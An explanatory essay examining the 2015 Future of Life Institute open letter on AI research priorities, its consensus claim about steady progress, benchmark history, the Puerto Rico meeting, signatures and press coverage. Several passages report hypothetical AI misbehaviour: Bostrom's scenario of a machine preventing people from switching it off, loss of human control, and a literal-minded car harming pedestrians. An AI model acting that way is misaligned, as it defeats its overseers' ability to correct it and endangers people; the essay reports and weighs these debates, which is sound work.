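# The 2015 consensus that AI is progressing steadily and its impact on society is growing

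## What did the 2015 letter claim, and what was AI like at the time?

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) is an open letter about artificial intelligence (AI), the branch of computer science that builds machines able to perceive, learn, reason and make decisions. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from powerful technologies, published it in January 2015, shortly after a private meeting of AI researchers and other experts in Puerto Rico. The signatories, who included many of the field's best-known people, asked for research on making AI "robust and beneficial", meaning that it reliably does what people want, to society's benefit. They started from what they called a "broad consensus" that "AI research is progressing steadily" and that "its impact on ...".

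According to the letter, AI researchers had concentrated for about twenty years on "intelligent agents", systems that perceive an environment and act in it, and had judged intelligence by the quality of a system's decisions, plans and inferences. They had come to share methods with statisticians, control engineers and neuroscientists, drawing on probability theory, decision theory and statistical learning. These methods, together with more data and faster computers, brought successes on separate tasks such as speech recognition, image classification and machine translation. Once a system is good enough to sell, even a small improvement can be worth a lot of money, so companies pay for more research, which brings further improvements. In Khatchadourian's *The Doomsday Invention* (2015), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the example of a one per cent gain in an algorithm that recommends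 books on Amazon. The signatories concluded that it was time to study how to reap AI's benefits while avoiding "potential pitfalls".

That commercial loop is slightly at odds with the word "steadily". If progress attracts money and money funds more progress, the pace should increase, unless the remaining problems get harder at about the same rate. The signatories asserted that the loop existed but did not claim that progress would speed up.

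A longer paper on research priorities accompanied the letter and listed the research the signatories had in mind. In it, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) repeated the consensus sentence word for word. The kind of work they proposed is now usually called AI safety research, which aims mainly to reduce the risks of AI systems rather than to make them more capable.

### What the sentence commits a signatory to

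"Steadily" means that progress is even but doesn't specify its speed, which people close to the letter described quite differently. Galef (2015), announcing the letter for the institute in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*, wrote of "rapid progress". Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist who signed the letter, judged in *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of talk slides, that progress appeared "to be accelerating dramatically". Thomas Dietterich and Eric Horvitz, the president and a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, also signed. In *Rise of Concerns about AI*, however, Dietterich and Horvitz (2015) saw "slow, yet steady progress" on "wedges" of intelligence such as computer vision and planning, and "surprisingly little progress" towards the general intelligence that most people associate with the term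 AI.

So the sentence doesn't cover how close anyone was to human-level AI. Surveys of researchers call this high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), though the definition varies between surveys. Superintelligence means AI that goes further and greatly exceeds human ability in virtually all domains. Opinions on both differed widely in 2015. Edward Feigenbaum, an emeritus professor at Stanford, told Khatchadourian that AI was "eons away". Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that most experts thought human-level AI was at least decades away, and possibly centuries. Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who was the institute's president, reported in an essay for Edge that most of the AI researchers at the Puerto Rico meeting thought there was a more than 50% chance it would arrive within their lifetimes. Russell and his co-authors conceded that such estimates "vary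 widely between researchers". Someone who shared Feigenbaum's view could still accept the consensus sentence.

Optimists and pessimists could both sign a statement that AI's impact would grow, because it left open how large the impact would be and whether it would be good or bad. Russell and colleagues saw AI's effect on the economy growing, but acknowledged "disagreement about the exact nature of this impact" and about how to separate it from the effect of other information technology. Omohundro (2015), in *2014—A Turning Point in AI And Robotics*, cited a forecast by the consultancy McKinsey that these technologies would create more than 50 trillion dollars of economic value by 2025. Stuart Armstrong, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, warned in early 2014 that computers might take over jobs faster than new ones appeared, as the Oxford Martin School reported.

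The letter gave no date for its forecast that AI's impact on society was "likely to increase", and that impact was already substantial. Dietterich and Horvitz (2015), in *Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, pointed out that AI methods planned car journeys, found faces in photographs, and supplied search results and traffic predictions to hundreds of millions of people a day. The forecast would have failed only if people had stopped taking up products whose use was spreading every year.

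The words "broad consensus" have the weakest support. Neither the letter nor the priorities paper cites a survey or any other source for them. A survey can suffer from non-response bias if the researchers who answer hold different views from those who don't. It can also suffer from framing effects, where logically equivalent wordings of a question draw different answers. Still, readers can at least check a survey. Selman's slides indicate where agreement ended in early 2015. He told his colleagues that more AI researchers now saw human-level AI approaching, but that there was "no consensus on what should be done about this".

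At its most modest, the consensus sentence means that programs were getting measurably better at particular tasks and that more people would feel the effects. Almost nobody in the field could have denied that. The sentence does not include the disputed claims that progress was speeding up, that success on separate tasks would add up to general intelligence, or that AI might escape human control, though a reader who already believed them could easily read them into it.

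### Deep learning and the results of 2012–15

Most of the progress that people had in mind in January 2015 came from deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. A neural network is a program made of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit adds up weighted signals from the layer before and passes on a result. In training, the computer compares the network's outputs with the right answers for many examples and adjusts the weights a little at a time to reduce the error. Having many layers lets later ones build complicated patterns, such as a face or a spoken word, out of simpler patterns detected by earlier ones.

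The clearest record is that of an annual contest in image recognition. Entrants trained their programs on about 1.2 million photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, and then had them sort new photographs into 1,000 categories. Each program could make five guesses per picture. Its "top-5 error" is the share of pictures for which all five were wrong. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the organisers' own account, gives these winning results for entrants who used only the contest's data:

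| Year | Winner | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | 28.2% |
| 2011 | XRCE | 25.8% |
| 2012 | SuperVision (AlexNet) | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% |

The organisers described "a steady reduction of error every year", and the column does fall every year. But the 2012 winner, a University of Toronto network with 60 million adjustable weights, was the only deep learning entry that year, according to *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019). The runner-up, which used older methods, scored 26.2%, slightly worse than the 2011 winner. The categories changed a little between the two contests, so the comparison is rough, but the older methods seem to have stopped improving on this test just as deep learning overtook them. By 2014 nearly every entrant had switched. The same five numbers can therefore be read as steady progress, if one follows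 the best result each year, or as a sudden break, if one follows the method behind it.

The familiar "human-level" error rate of about 5% is one well-practised person's score. The organisers asked two volunteers to do the same task as the networks. One practised on 500 images and then got 5.1% of 1,500 test pictures wrong, which beat GoogLeNet. The other practised on only 100 images and got 12.0% wrong, often because they overlooked the right category in the long list. In February 2015, a month after the letter, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) reported a network with an error of 4.94%, the first published result below the 5.1% human score. It added that this did not show machine vision to be better than human vision at recognising objects in general. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) says ResNet was first, but ResNet's 3.57% came later, when it won the 2015 contest. GoogLeNet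 had trouble with small or thin objects, photographs altered by filters, and drawings and statues, none of which gave people much difficulty.

Speech recognition has a longer history, and its progress was more gradual. Researchers usually test programs on recorded telephone conversations between strangers and measure the word error rate, roughly the proportion of words the program gets wrong. In *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System*, Saon, Kuo and colleagues (2015) traced this rate from 43% in 1995 to 19.3% in 2000 and 15.2% in 2004. Deep networks allowed several groups to reach 12–14% with much simpler systems, and IBM's own system had reached 8.0% by May 2015. The test recordings changed over the years, so these figures are better evidence that error rates fell than of how fast they fell. The IBM team put human error at about 4% and expected machines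 to match it within a decade.

In December 2013, *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih et al., 2013) described a program that learned to play 1980s video games from the pixels on the screen and the score, with no description of the rules. The program, a deep Q-network, estimates how many points will eventually follow from each possible joystick move. After a move, it compares that estimate with the points it has just won plus its estimate for the best next move, and adjusts its weights to reduce the difference. It also stores past moves and trains on random samples of them, which makes learning easier. With the same design and settings for every game, it did better than all earlier programs in six of the seven games tested. The method was general, but *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network that had learned one game could not play another well.

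Mnih and his colleagues worked at DeepMind, a small London company that Google bought in January 2014. Google did not disclose the price. The news report *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014) put it at between 400 and 500 million dollars, and The Guardian put it at £400 million, or about 650 million dollars. Either was a large sum for a firm known mainly for a program that played old computer games, and the sale is probably the clearest example of the investment loop that the signatories described a year later. Selman thought the commercial interest of Google, Facebook and the Chinese search company Baidu was on a scale "never seen before in our field".

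AI's progress surprised even researchers. In October 2014 Tomaso Poggio of MIT said in an interview that describing the content of an image would need another cycle of basic research, lasting at least twenty years. A month later, Khatchadourian relates, Google announced a network that could caption photographs with phrases such as "people shopping at an outdoor market". Poggio replied that the system merely associated objects with words and did not understand what it saw. He had a point about the limits of AI at the time. Robots could barely open doors, and Selman's slides list as unsolved a question a child could answer: if a large ball crashes through a table "because it was made of Styrofoam", what was made of Styrofoam?

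### Why steady progress was worth asserting

The 2015 letter's claim that AI research was progressing steadily meant more than it would have in most sciences, because AI had stalled before. The field had been through two "AI winters", periods when funders and the public lost faith in it after it failed to deliver what its leaders had promised. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported to Britain's Science Research Council that AI had fallen far short of its aims, and in the years that followed British and American funders cut their support. Interest returned in the 1980s, when companies spent heavily on expert systems (programs that apply hand-written rules to imitate a specialist's judgement) and on special computers to run them. The market for those computers collapsed in 1987, many expert systems proved expensive to maintain, and money became scarce again into the 1990s.

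According to Selman's slides, the core ideas behind neural networks date from the mid-1980s, but the networks needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data to work well, and many researchers gave up on them in the meantime. Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who all signed the 2015 letter, did not give up. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* quotes their later remark that computer vision researchers had "largely forsaken" the type of network that won in 2012.

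Against this background, by writing "steadily" the signatories in effect denied that the excitement of 2012–15 was another boom about to end in disappointment. They were confident because AI now earned money in ordinary products. This is a fair reason but not a conclusive one, since the boom of the 1980s was commercial too, and a cycle in which good results attract investment can reverse when results disappoint. Unlike in the 1980s, though, the products of 2015 already had hundreds of millions of users, and error rates on public tests gave outsiders some way to check the field's claims.

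### The alarm of 2014

The letter also appeared when AI was in the news for reasons that many researchers disliked. In 2014 Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a dense philosophical book that became a best-seller. He argued that a machine far more intelligent than people could threaten human survival unless its makers managed its development with great care. His concern centered on an intelligence explosion, a hypothetical rapid rise in AI ability as AI systems improve AI systems. Even with a harmless objective and no hatred of people, such a machine might gather resources or prevent people from switching it off, because doing so would help it reach its goal. Before the book, the topic had been mostly confined to conference papers, edited volumes and journalistic books. Brundage (2015) considered Bostrom's treatment clearer, more rigorous and more comprehensive than earlier work.

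Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, recommended the book on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". The physicist Stephen Hawking wrote an article that year with Russell, Tegmark and the physicist Frank Wilczek. They argued that AI's short-term impact depends on who controls it, and its long-term impact on "whether it can be controlled at all" (quoted in a University of Georgia newsletter, 2015). In December 2014 Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could mean the end of the human race. IFLScience wrote that his remarks "kicked off a renewed debate".

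Many people who built AI systems thought this was badly misjudged. One was Oren Etzioni, chief executive of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle. In a reply to Musk and Hawking, which the blog The Dragon's Tales reposted in *TIme to Talk Intelligently About AI* (2014), he argued that the popular fear confuses intelligence with autonomy by assuming that a clever enough computer will form goals and a will of its own. A few weeks later Etzioni signed the same letter as Musk and Hawking. He could do so because the letter refers to "pitfalls" without mentioning superintelligence or extinction, and the priorities paper discusses superintelligence only as one subject for long-term research. Tegmark complained in his Edge essay that, within a day of publication, some newspapers and websites had described the letter as "apocalyptic" and as a warning of "a robot uprising".

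## How was the letter written, and what do its signatures show?

### The San Juan meeting

The letter came out of a private meeting in San Juan on 2–5 January 2015. The Future of Life Institute, a volunteer-run group founded in 2014, hosted it. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype and co-founder of the institute, helped pay for the meeting. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a research group on threats to human survival that Tallinn also co-founded, gave its support too.

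Eleven people planned the conference programme, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015). The institute was new and obscure, but most of the planners were already well known. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman had founded DeepMind. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, had written the standard AI textbook together. Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman had chaired an AAAI panel on AI's long-term future in 2008–09, and Francesca Rossi was president of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI). The others were Max Tegmark, the MIT economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the roboticist Murray Shanahan.

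The organisers kept the press out and adopted what they called Chatham House rules, under which nobody could pass on another person's talk or remarks without permission. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) described "a genuinely secretive event" and reported that the organisers would not supply a full list of attendees even afterwards. The rules presumably helped people to speak frankly, but they also left outsiders unable to tell how much the participants had disagreed. Sources differ on attendance. Conn's review of the year for the institute, *2015* (2015), gives about 80, Popular Science gives roughly 70, and the caption to the group photograph has 79 names.

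The programme, "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", had five three-hour sessions, with long breaks for discussion on the beach. After a morning of overview talks, economists and others asked how to gain from AI without harming workers. On Sunday morning, Hassabis and two other researchers spoke on whether, when and how human-level AI would come. A session called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" followed later that day, with talks by Nick Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Elon Musk. The panel included Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small Californian non-profit that works on how to keep smarter-than-human machines in line with human interests. The last session was about law. The organisers remarked in the programme that if self-driving cars halved America's 32,000 annual road deaths, the makers would still face 16,000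 lawsuits.

People at the meeting came away with different impressions. Nate Soares, a MIRI researcher who became its director that summer, had expected to spend the weekend answering people who thought superintelligent machines posed no serious risk, but wrote in MIRI's *An Astounding Year* (2015) that there was instead "a rapidly-formed consensus that many challenges lie ahead". Selman told Popular Science, in the week the letter came out, that an AI takeover was "not that big of a worry for us", and thought it a research subject for "a few people". Tegmark recalled in the essay for Edge that the researchers "laughed hard" when someone brought up the charge that people who worry about AI don't understand computers.

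None of these witnesses was neutral. Soares was writing the day before MIRI opened a fundraising campaign, Selman was trying to calm the press coverage, and Tegmark had organised the meeting. Their accounts are consistent if the participants agreed that AI needed more research of this kind, which is all the letter covers, but still disagreed about superintelligence.

### Who wrote the letter and the priorities paper

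Russell drafted the letter and signed it first, according to the World Economic Forum's *The concerns of an artificial intelligence expert* (2015). The BBC's *Experts pledge to rein in AI research* credited the institute with drafting it. Both may be right, since Russell sat on the institute's scientific advisory board. The letter circulated at the conference, according to an Oxford participant's note on the Future of Humanity Institute's website (2015), and Conn wrote that by the end "essentially everyone had signed". Attendees therefore had at most a few days to consider the text, and none of these accounts mentions any discussion of the consensus sentence.

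Russell and Tegmark wrote the Future of Life Institute's priorities paper with Daniel Dewey of the Future of Humanity Institute. In the acknowledgements, the three credit János Kramár and Richard Mallah with "major input" to the first version. They also thank 18 people by name for comments, including Hassabis, Horvitz, Rossi, Selman, Thomas Dietterich and Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director.

MIRI's research also influenced the paper. Soares recalled that its staff had compiled a technical agenda in preparation for San Juan. The priorities paper cites six of MIRI's technical reports, all in the half on long-term research. That is a large share for a research team of three, MIRI's size in mid-2015, but few others had published on those questions. Soares estimated that a year earlier, fewer than five people in the world had been working full-time on aligning advanced AI.

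### Counting the signatures

The Future of Life Institute published the letter on 11 January 2015. That day, CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) reprinted the full text and reported over 70 signatures, roughly the number of people who had been in San Juan. The Register's *Hawking and friends* (2015) reported more than 150 a day later. The Star's *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015) reported "hundreds" on 13 January, and CIO's undated *Tech industry wants to develop AI, smart machines sensibly* reported more than 1,000. Nearly 7,000 people had signed by the time AI Magazine, the AAAI's quarterly, printed the letter in its winter 2015 issue. A February 2016 version of the priorities paper gives the number as "over 8,000".

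In 2026 the Future of Life Institute gives the number of signatures as 11,251 at the top of the letter's web page but still has "over 8,000" further down. It also dates the letter 28 October 2015, nine months after CSER reprinted it. Conn mentions that the institute launched a new website that October, and the software probably stamped old material with new dates. The page about the January conference also has an October date.

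About 3,000 of the signatures arrived after early 2016, when people had seen much more progress in AI, so the total doesn't measure opinion in January 2015. The institute's selection of prominent signatories now ends with Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, who is not on the early list in AI Magazine.

The Future of Life Institute (2016) says it verified email addresses, filtered out spam and duplicates, and had a member of staff review each name. For some signatories it also made direct contact or found a public declaration. These checks make it likely that the signatories are real people who meant to sign, but they did not test anyone's knowledge of AI. *Letter calls for more research into artificial intelligence* (2015), an article in the student newspaper Calvin Chimes, pointed out that the institute asked for no qualifications. AI Magazine's editor found artists, filmmakers,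 health-care professionals and students among the 7,000 signatories, as well as "many AAAI Fellows", members whom the society has honoured for their research.

### The names on the list

AI Magazine printed the names of the 112 earliest signatories. The editor says they appear "in order", but they fall into such neat groups that somebody probably sorted them. The list begins with Russell, Dietterich, Horvitz, Selman and Rossi, who include the presidents of the AAAI and IJCAI. Michael Wooldridge, who chaired the European coordinating committee of AI societies, also signed, as did two more former presidents of the AAAI. Several signatories ran journals, including Dan Roth of the Journal of AI Research and Moshe Vardi of Communications of the ACM.

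Many signatories worked in industry. Fifteen of the 112 came from Google or its subsidiary DeepMind, including Norvig, Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever. Others included Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory, Guruduth Banavar, who worked on cognitive computing at IBM, and Christopher Bishop, a senior scientist at Microsoft. Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal also signed.

At least 20 others, including Bostrom and Yudkowsky, worked for or had founded the Future of Life Institute, CSER, MIRI or the Future of Humanity Institute, which are all concerned with large-scale risks. This group made up nearly a fifth of the early list but a tiny fraction of the people working on AI worldwide. Other signatories had made their names in other fields, including Musk, the physicists Stephen Hawking and Frank Wilczek, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and the geneticist George Church.

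The group photograph and participants' biographies in the Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* name at least 84 people who went to San Juan, and 67 of them are among the 112. The remaining 17 include Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (the method behind DeepMind's Atari program), who gave one of the opening talks. They also include the economists Robin Hanson and Andrew McAfee, the neuroscientist Christof Koch and Google's general counsel, Kent Walker. Any of them may have signed later, and nobody recorded a refusal. Still, "essentially everyone" seems a slight overstatement, because the list includes about four-fifths of the attendees named.

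About 60% of the early signatories had just spent a weekend together at a meeting hosted by the institute that was asking them to sign. The other 45 are more informative about the field because they signed without that experience. They include Hinton, LeCun, Bengio, Etzioni, Wooldridge, Vardi and Roth, as well as Horvitz and Norvig, who had helped plan the meeting but don't seem to have attended it.

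### How the press turned it into a warning

The letter asks for "expanded research". Within a day or two, the BBC ran the headline "Experts pledge to rein in AI research", which is nearly the opposite. The report below it was more accurate, describing a pledge to make sure that AI research benefits mankind, but it had a sub-heading "Rampant AI" and a video of Hawking explaining how machines could supersede people. *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines* (Statt, 2015), on the technology site CNET, opened with "a sociopathic supercomputer that could enslave mankind", though only to say that it was decades away. The Register used the sub-heading "*Cough* Don't enslave us *cough*".

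Other outlets were more careful. The Star reported a call for a renewed focus on safety and ethics. CIO mentioned AI "beyond human control" under its headline but described the priorities paper in some detail, including its questions about liability and self-driving cars. But even sober reports tended to lead with the two most famous signatories, neither of whom was an AI researcher. IT Pro's *Stephen Hawking signs open letter against AI "pitfalls"* is typical. The letter's argument uses the word "pitfalls" once, near a stated hope of eradicating disease and poverty.

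Popular Science called the letter "a pretty bloodless affair" and criticized the BBC and CNET for not quoting anyone who had worked on it. Selman told the magazine that the letter was meant to calm this kind of alarm and draw attention to nearer-term problems, such as a mortgage lender's software breaking privacy law by searching too deeply into an applicant's data. Viktoriya Krakovna, a co-founder of the institute, said they had wanted to show that AI researchers were "a community of responsible people".

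Still, the reporters had grounds for connecting the letter with superintelligence. The institute existed to reduce risks to humanity's survival, and the University of Washington's *UW’s Calo, Weld advocate research for ‘robust, beneficial’ artificial intelligence* (2015), a friendly notice about two of its professors who had signed, described it as focusing on risks from human-level AI. When Musk publicly promised $10 million for research, with talk of outcomes from which civilisation might not recover, Popular Science updated its own article to admit that it had underplayed the institute's interest in superintelligence. Some of the people behind the letter were much more worried than its mild wording suggests.

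The first 70 or so people signed the letter before any newspaper had described it. Almost all of the thousands who signed later could have first heard of it as a warning from Hawking and Musk, and some of them may have signed to endorse that warning.

### What a signature is evidence of

A survey reports how many people in a defined group agree, but an open letter records only those who choose to sign. People who disagree mostly do nothing, and so do people who never saw the letter or don't like signing things. Nobody knows how many AI researchers read this letter and decided against signing. Its 11,251 signatures are not all from qualified researchers, and even if they were, they wouldn't show what proportion of researchers agreed.

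The institute gives only a combined count of signatures for the January letter, though it could have broken the figure down. When it published a letter against autonomous weapons in July 2015, it counted over 3,000 AI and robotics researchers separately from over 17,000 other signatories. Combined figures depend heavily on publicity. The institute's 2023 call for a pause in training the largest AI systems drew 31,810 signatures, nearly three times as many as the January letter, but this doesn't show that three times as many experts agreed with it.

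A signature also covers the whole letter, which uses the claim of consensus as a premise for its main purpose, a request for research. Someone who wanted that research could sign without having thought much about whether progress was steady or whether others in the field believed it was. Signatories could report their own opinions, but few had any systematic knowledge of what thousands of colleagues thought, so their signatures are weak evidence of a wider consensus.

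Others besides Galef turned "steadily" into something faster. Tilli (2015), a project manager at the Future of Humanity Institute who attended and signed, wrote in Slate that according to the letter AI research "is advancing very quickly". A commentary published in the week of the letter by CRASSH, a humanities research centre in Cambridge, described "rapid improvements on problems where progress has been very slow until now", which, taken literally, is a jump. Selman, who also signed, expected particular abilities such as speech and vision to reach human level within 10 or 20 years, but suspected "fundamental barriers" to computers becoming great programmers or mathematicians.

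The philosopher of science Boaz Miller argues that agreement among experts is a good sign that they are right only when knowledge is the best explanation for it, better than a shared bias, a common interest or a common enemy. He considers this likely under three conditions: the experts mean the same thing by their terms and share standards of evidence, several independent lines of evidence support the same conclusion, and the people who agree are socially diverse.

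The letter does badly on the first condition, because "steadily" and "impact" meant different things to different signatories. It does well on the second, at least on the modest reading of the sentence, because falling error rates in image and speech recognition, the spread of AI products and the sums companies were paying for AI firms were fairly separate signs of progress. The signatories were only partly diverse. The early list includes rivals from industry and academia, as well as both sceptics about superintelligence and people who had devoted their careers to it. But most of them came from one meeting, nearly all worked in North America or Europe, and almost everyone who worked on AI had an interest in the field looking successful. This kind of expert agreement deserves some trust on the claim that programs were getting better, though the public test results deserve more.

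The best reason to take the signatures seriously is that signing exposed people to criticism, and people who accept that probably believe what they have signed. The leaders of AI's main societies and several of its largest laboratories signed a request for research on what might go wrong with their own products, weeks after Hawking's warning on the BBC, which many people in the field thought misjudged. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark wrote in the priorities paper that people had called their agenda "anti-AI", a description they "vigorously contest". In December 2015 Robert Atkinson, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, blamed "Luddite-induced paranoia". Russell and Tegmark (2015), in *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites*, called the charge "rather bizarre".

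Krakovna's remark about responsible people suggests that signing could also improve a researcher's reputation, and signing was less risky once Dietterich, Hassabis and LeCun were on the list. More importantly, the critics objected to the worry about AI's risks, so the signatures are fairly good evidence that many leading researchers sincerely thought research on those risks worth doing. They are much weaker evidence for the consensus sentence, since the head of an AI laboratory risked nothing by agreeing that AI was making progress.

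## What did the AI profession's own bodies say about progress and impact?

Statements from the field's own institutions might be a better guide to researchers' opinions than the letter's self-selected signatories. Five appeared between 2009 and 2016. The chairs of an AAAI panel published the first. Eric Horvitz, who had convened that panel as AAAI president, wrote the second, a plan for a hundred-year study of AI at Stanford University. Horvitz and Thomas Dietterich wrote two more in 2015, and the fifth was the Stanford study's first report, published in 2016.

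### The AAAI panel of 2008–09

Horvitz set up the Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures in 2008 and chaired it with Bart Selman. According to AAAI, the panel's 25 members were to consider when AI might succeed, how success would change society, and whether people could lose control of intelligent machines. After several months of email and phone calls, most of them met for two days in February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California.

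Horvitz and Selman (2009) summarised the findings that August in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*. They called it an interim report, and no final one seems to have followed, since AAAI's page about the panel still links only to this one. It is the chairs' account of what the members thought, and it conveys their views with phrases like "a shared sense" rather than votes or names.

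In 2009, the chairs described AI as a field of "relatively graceful, ongoing progress" and added that AI scientists openly found the pace somewhat disappointing. But they saw the use of AI in real products accelerating. The 2015 consensus statement would therefore have matched researchers' views in 2009, despite their disappointment and three years before deep learning's success in the ImageNet contest.

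The panel's members were enthusiastic about AI's impact and expected great benefits in healthcare, transport, education and science. One subgroup, which looked for nearer-term problems, worried that criminals or hostile governments might build malware that learned about a person over a long period and then acted in secret. The chairs knew of no such case, but the panel wanted work on defences to start before there was one. Another subgroup, on ethics and law, asked who would be liable when an autonomous system did something costly that nobody had foreseen, and how people would react to machines that displayed emotions they did not have.

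The remaining subgroup, led by David McAllester, examined the long-term fears. The chairs reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a "singularity" (a sudden transformation of the world by machine intelligence) and any large-scale loss of control. Still, the members agreed that more research into understanding and verifying what complex systems might do would be valuable. Some also wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" and technical work on how likely its different versions were.

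These positions are consistent, since research can be worth doing even if the danger is unlikely, and better methods of checking complex software are useful anyway. But the subgroup also suggested telling the public that radical outcomes were improbable and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. This would have meant calling the probability low before anyone had done the research to find out whether it was, and the chairs did not give the scientists' reasons.

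Molecular biologists had also met at Asilomar, in 1975, to agree on safety rules during a moratorium on experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Horvitz and Selman liked the symbolism but thought the situations were very different, because the biologists had faced an urgent, fast-moving problem. Selman later recalled that the panel had seen no great urgency and had found the warnings, which came from outside AI, too alarmist.

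By early 2015, Selman believed that a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machine perception was starting to work. For decades, researchers had developed planning and reasoning methods assuming that something else would supply the perception. Once programs could interpret images and sound tolerably well, those methods became usable in the real world.

Some of the panel's members later changed their position considerably. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, listed Selman, McAllester and a third panellist, Michael Wellman, as signatories of its one-sentence statement. Brookings, a Washington think tank, quotes the statement as beginning "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Their signatures don't show how likely they thought extinction was, but they are hard to reconcile with the reassuring message that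 McAllester's subgroup had wanted to send.

### A study meant to last a century

Dietterich had also been on the panel. He told the charity evaluator GiveWell that the meeting had been interesting but had produced few concrete results (*A conversation with Tom Dietterich on April 28th, 2014*, 2014). Horvitz had concluded that many of the questions were too large for a single meeting. Early in 2014 he proposed a permanent programme to Stanford, which accepted it that June. The programme, called the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), would have a new panel assess the state of AI and its effects on people every five years for at least a century.

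Horvitz (2014), in *Reflections and Framing*, listed 18 subjects for these panels, from privacy and warfare to the philosophy of mind. He wanted the panels to ask what might surprise researchers and how well they had predicted past advances, but he made no claim about the pace of progress himself. He was more definite about impact. His main complaint was that good AI spread too slowly. Hospitals, for example, were not using methods that already worked, and he thought patients were dying unnecessarily as a result. He expected such missed opportunities to keep outweighing the concerns people had raised about AI.

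Loss of control was one of the 18 subjects. Horvitz asked whether it was possible, how it might happen and what research could make it less likely. He wanted it studied either way, because "anxieties need to be addressed even if they are unwarranted". Researchers might find that the feared outcomes were infeasible, or they might identify precautions. Under a separate heading, on safety, he asked whether a system could recognise when it did not know enough to act, and then turn to people for help.

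Horvitz also worried that public anxiety might slow or shut down valuable AI research. This gave him a reason to support research on long-term risk even if he did not believe in the risk. Support for such research from him, or from others who shared this worry, is therefore poor evidence that they thought the danger was real.

### Dietterich and Horvitz in 2015

On 26 January 2015, fifteen days after the Future of Life Institute published the letter, Dietterich and Horvitz published *Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* on the blog of the Computing Community Consortium, which promotes computing research. AAAI was holding its winter meeting in Texas at the time. The blog gave Dietterich's and Horvitz's AAAI titles, but they were writing in their own names.

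They singled out three risks: programming errors, cyberattacks, and the "Sorcerer's Apprentice" problem, where a machine carries out an instruction too literally. A self-driving car told to reach the airport as quickly as possible might drive at 300 miles an hour and run over pedestrians. They saw runaway superintelligence as the same kind of problem, since in both cases people have failed to instruct the machine properly. They wrote that doomsday scenarios belonged "more in the realm of science fiction than science fact". They asked governments and philanthropists to fund research on all three risks, and insisted that nobody should put AI in charge of dangerous systems without a high degree of assurance that it would behave safely.

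Readers disagreed about whether the science-fiction line or the call for more work mattered more. On LessWrong, a forum where many people worried about superintelligence, one member quoted the line as proof that Dietterich and Horvitz were playing the danger down. Others objected that the quotation stopped mid-paragraph, just before the call for more work. The member added the missing text and renamed the post *(misleading title removed)*. The post also contains a better criticism. Dietterich and Horvitz called the problem of literal-minded machines "not a new problem", but their remedy was a system that knows what people consider reasonable and notices when it has misunderstood, which nobody in 2015 could build. They also didn't consider whether superintelligence would make the problem qualitatively harder.

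Horvitz, who had signed the letter weeks earlier, was blunter in a video that month after receiving an AAAI prize. He said of losing control of AI, "I fundamentally don't think that's going to happen", according to ITPro's *Microsoft research chief hits back at AI doom & gloom*.

In October 2015 Dietterich and Horvitz published a revised version, *Rise of Concerns about AI*, as an opinion piece in Communications of the ACM, the magazine of the main international society for computing. This version contrasts steady progress on separate abilities with "surprisingly little progress" on general intelligence. It also lists five risks, two of them new. One is shared autonomy, the danger when control passes between a person and a machine. Airline accidents have happened because pilots who took over from the autopilot did not understand the situation. The other is the effect of automation on jobs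 and incomes, where they saw evidence that AI was partly responsible for the growing gap between economic output per person and the median wage.

All five risks follow from AI's growing use. A bug in a program that plans car journeys is a nuisance, but the same bug in a program that drives the car can kill someone. Attackers could change a system's behaviour by tampering with the data it learns from, which matters more once hospitals or power companies depend on the system. Someone who accepted the letter's claim about impact would have reason to fund this work even if they expected no progress towards general intelligence.

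The October version lowers the car's speed to 125 miles an hour and replaces the science-fiction line with an argument. Dietterich and Horvitz wrote that an intelligence explosion would run counter to what computer scientists understand about computational complexity, the study of how quickly the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow with its size. For some problems, the time and memory grow so fast that even a much more powerful computer can handle only slightly larger cases. If designing a cleverer machine is such a problem, each round of self-improvement will gain less than the one before.

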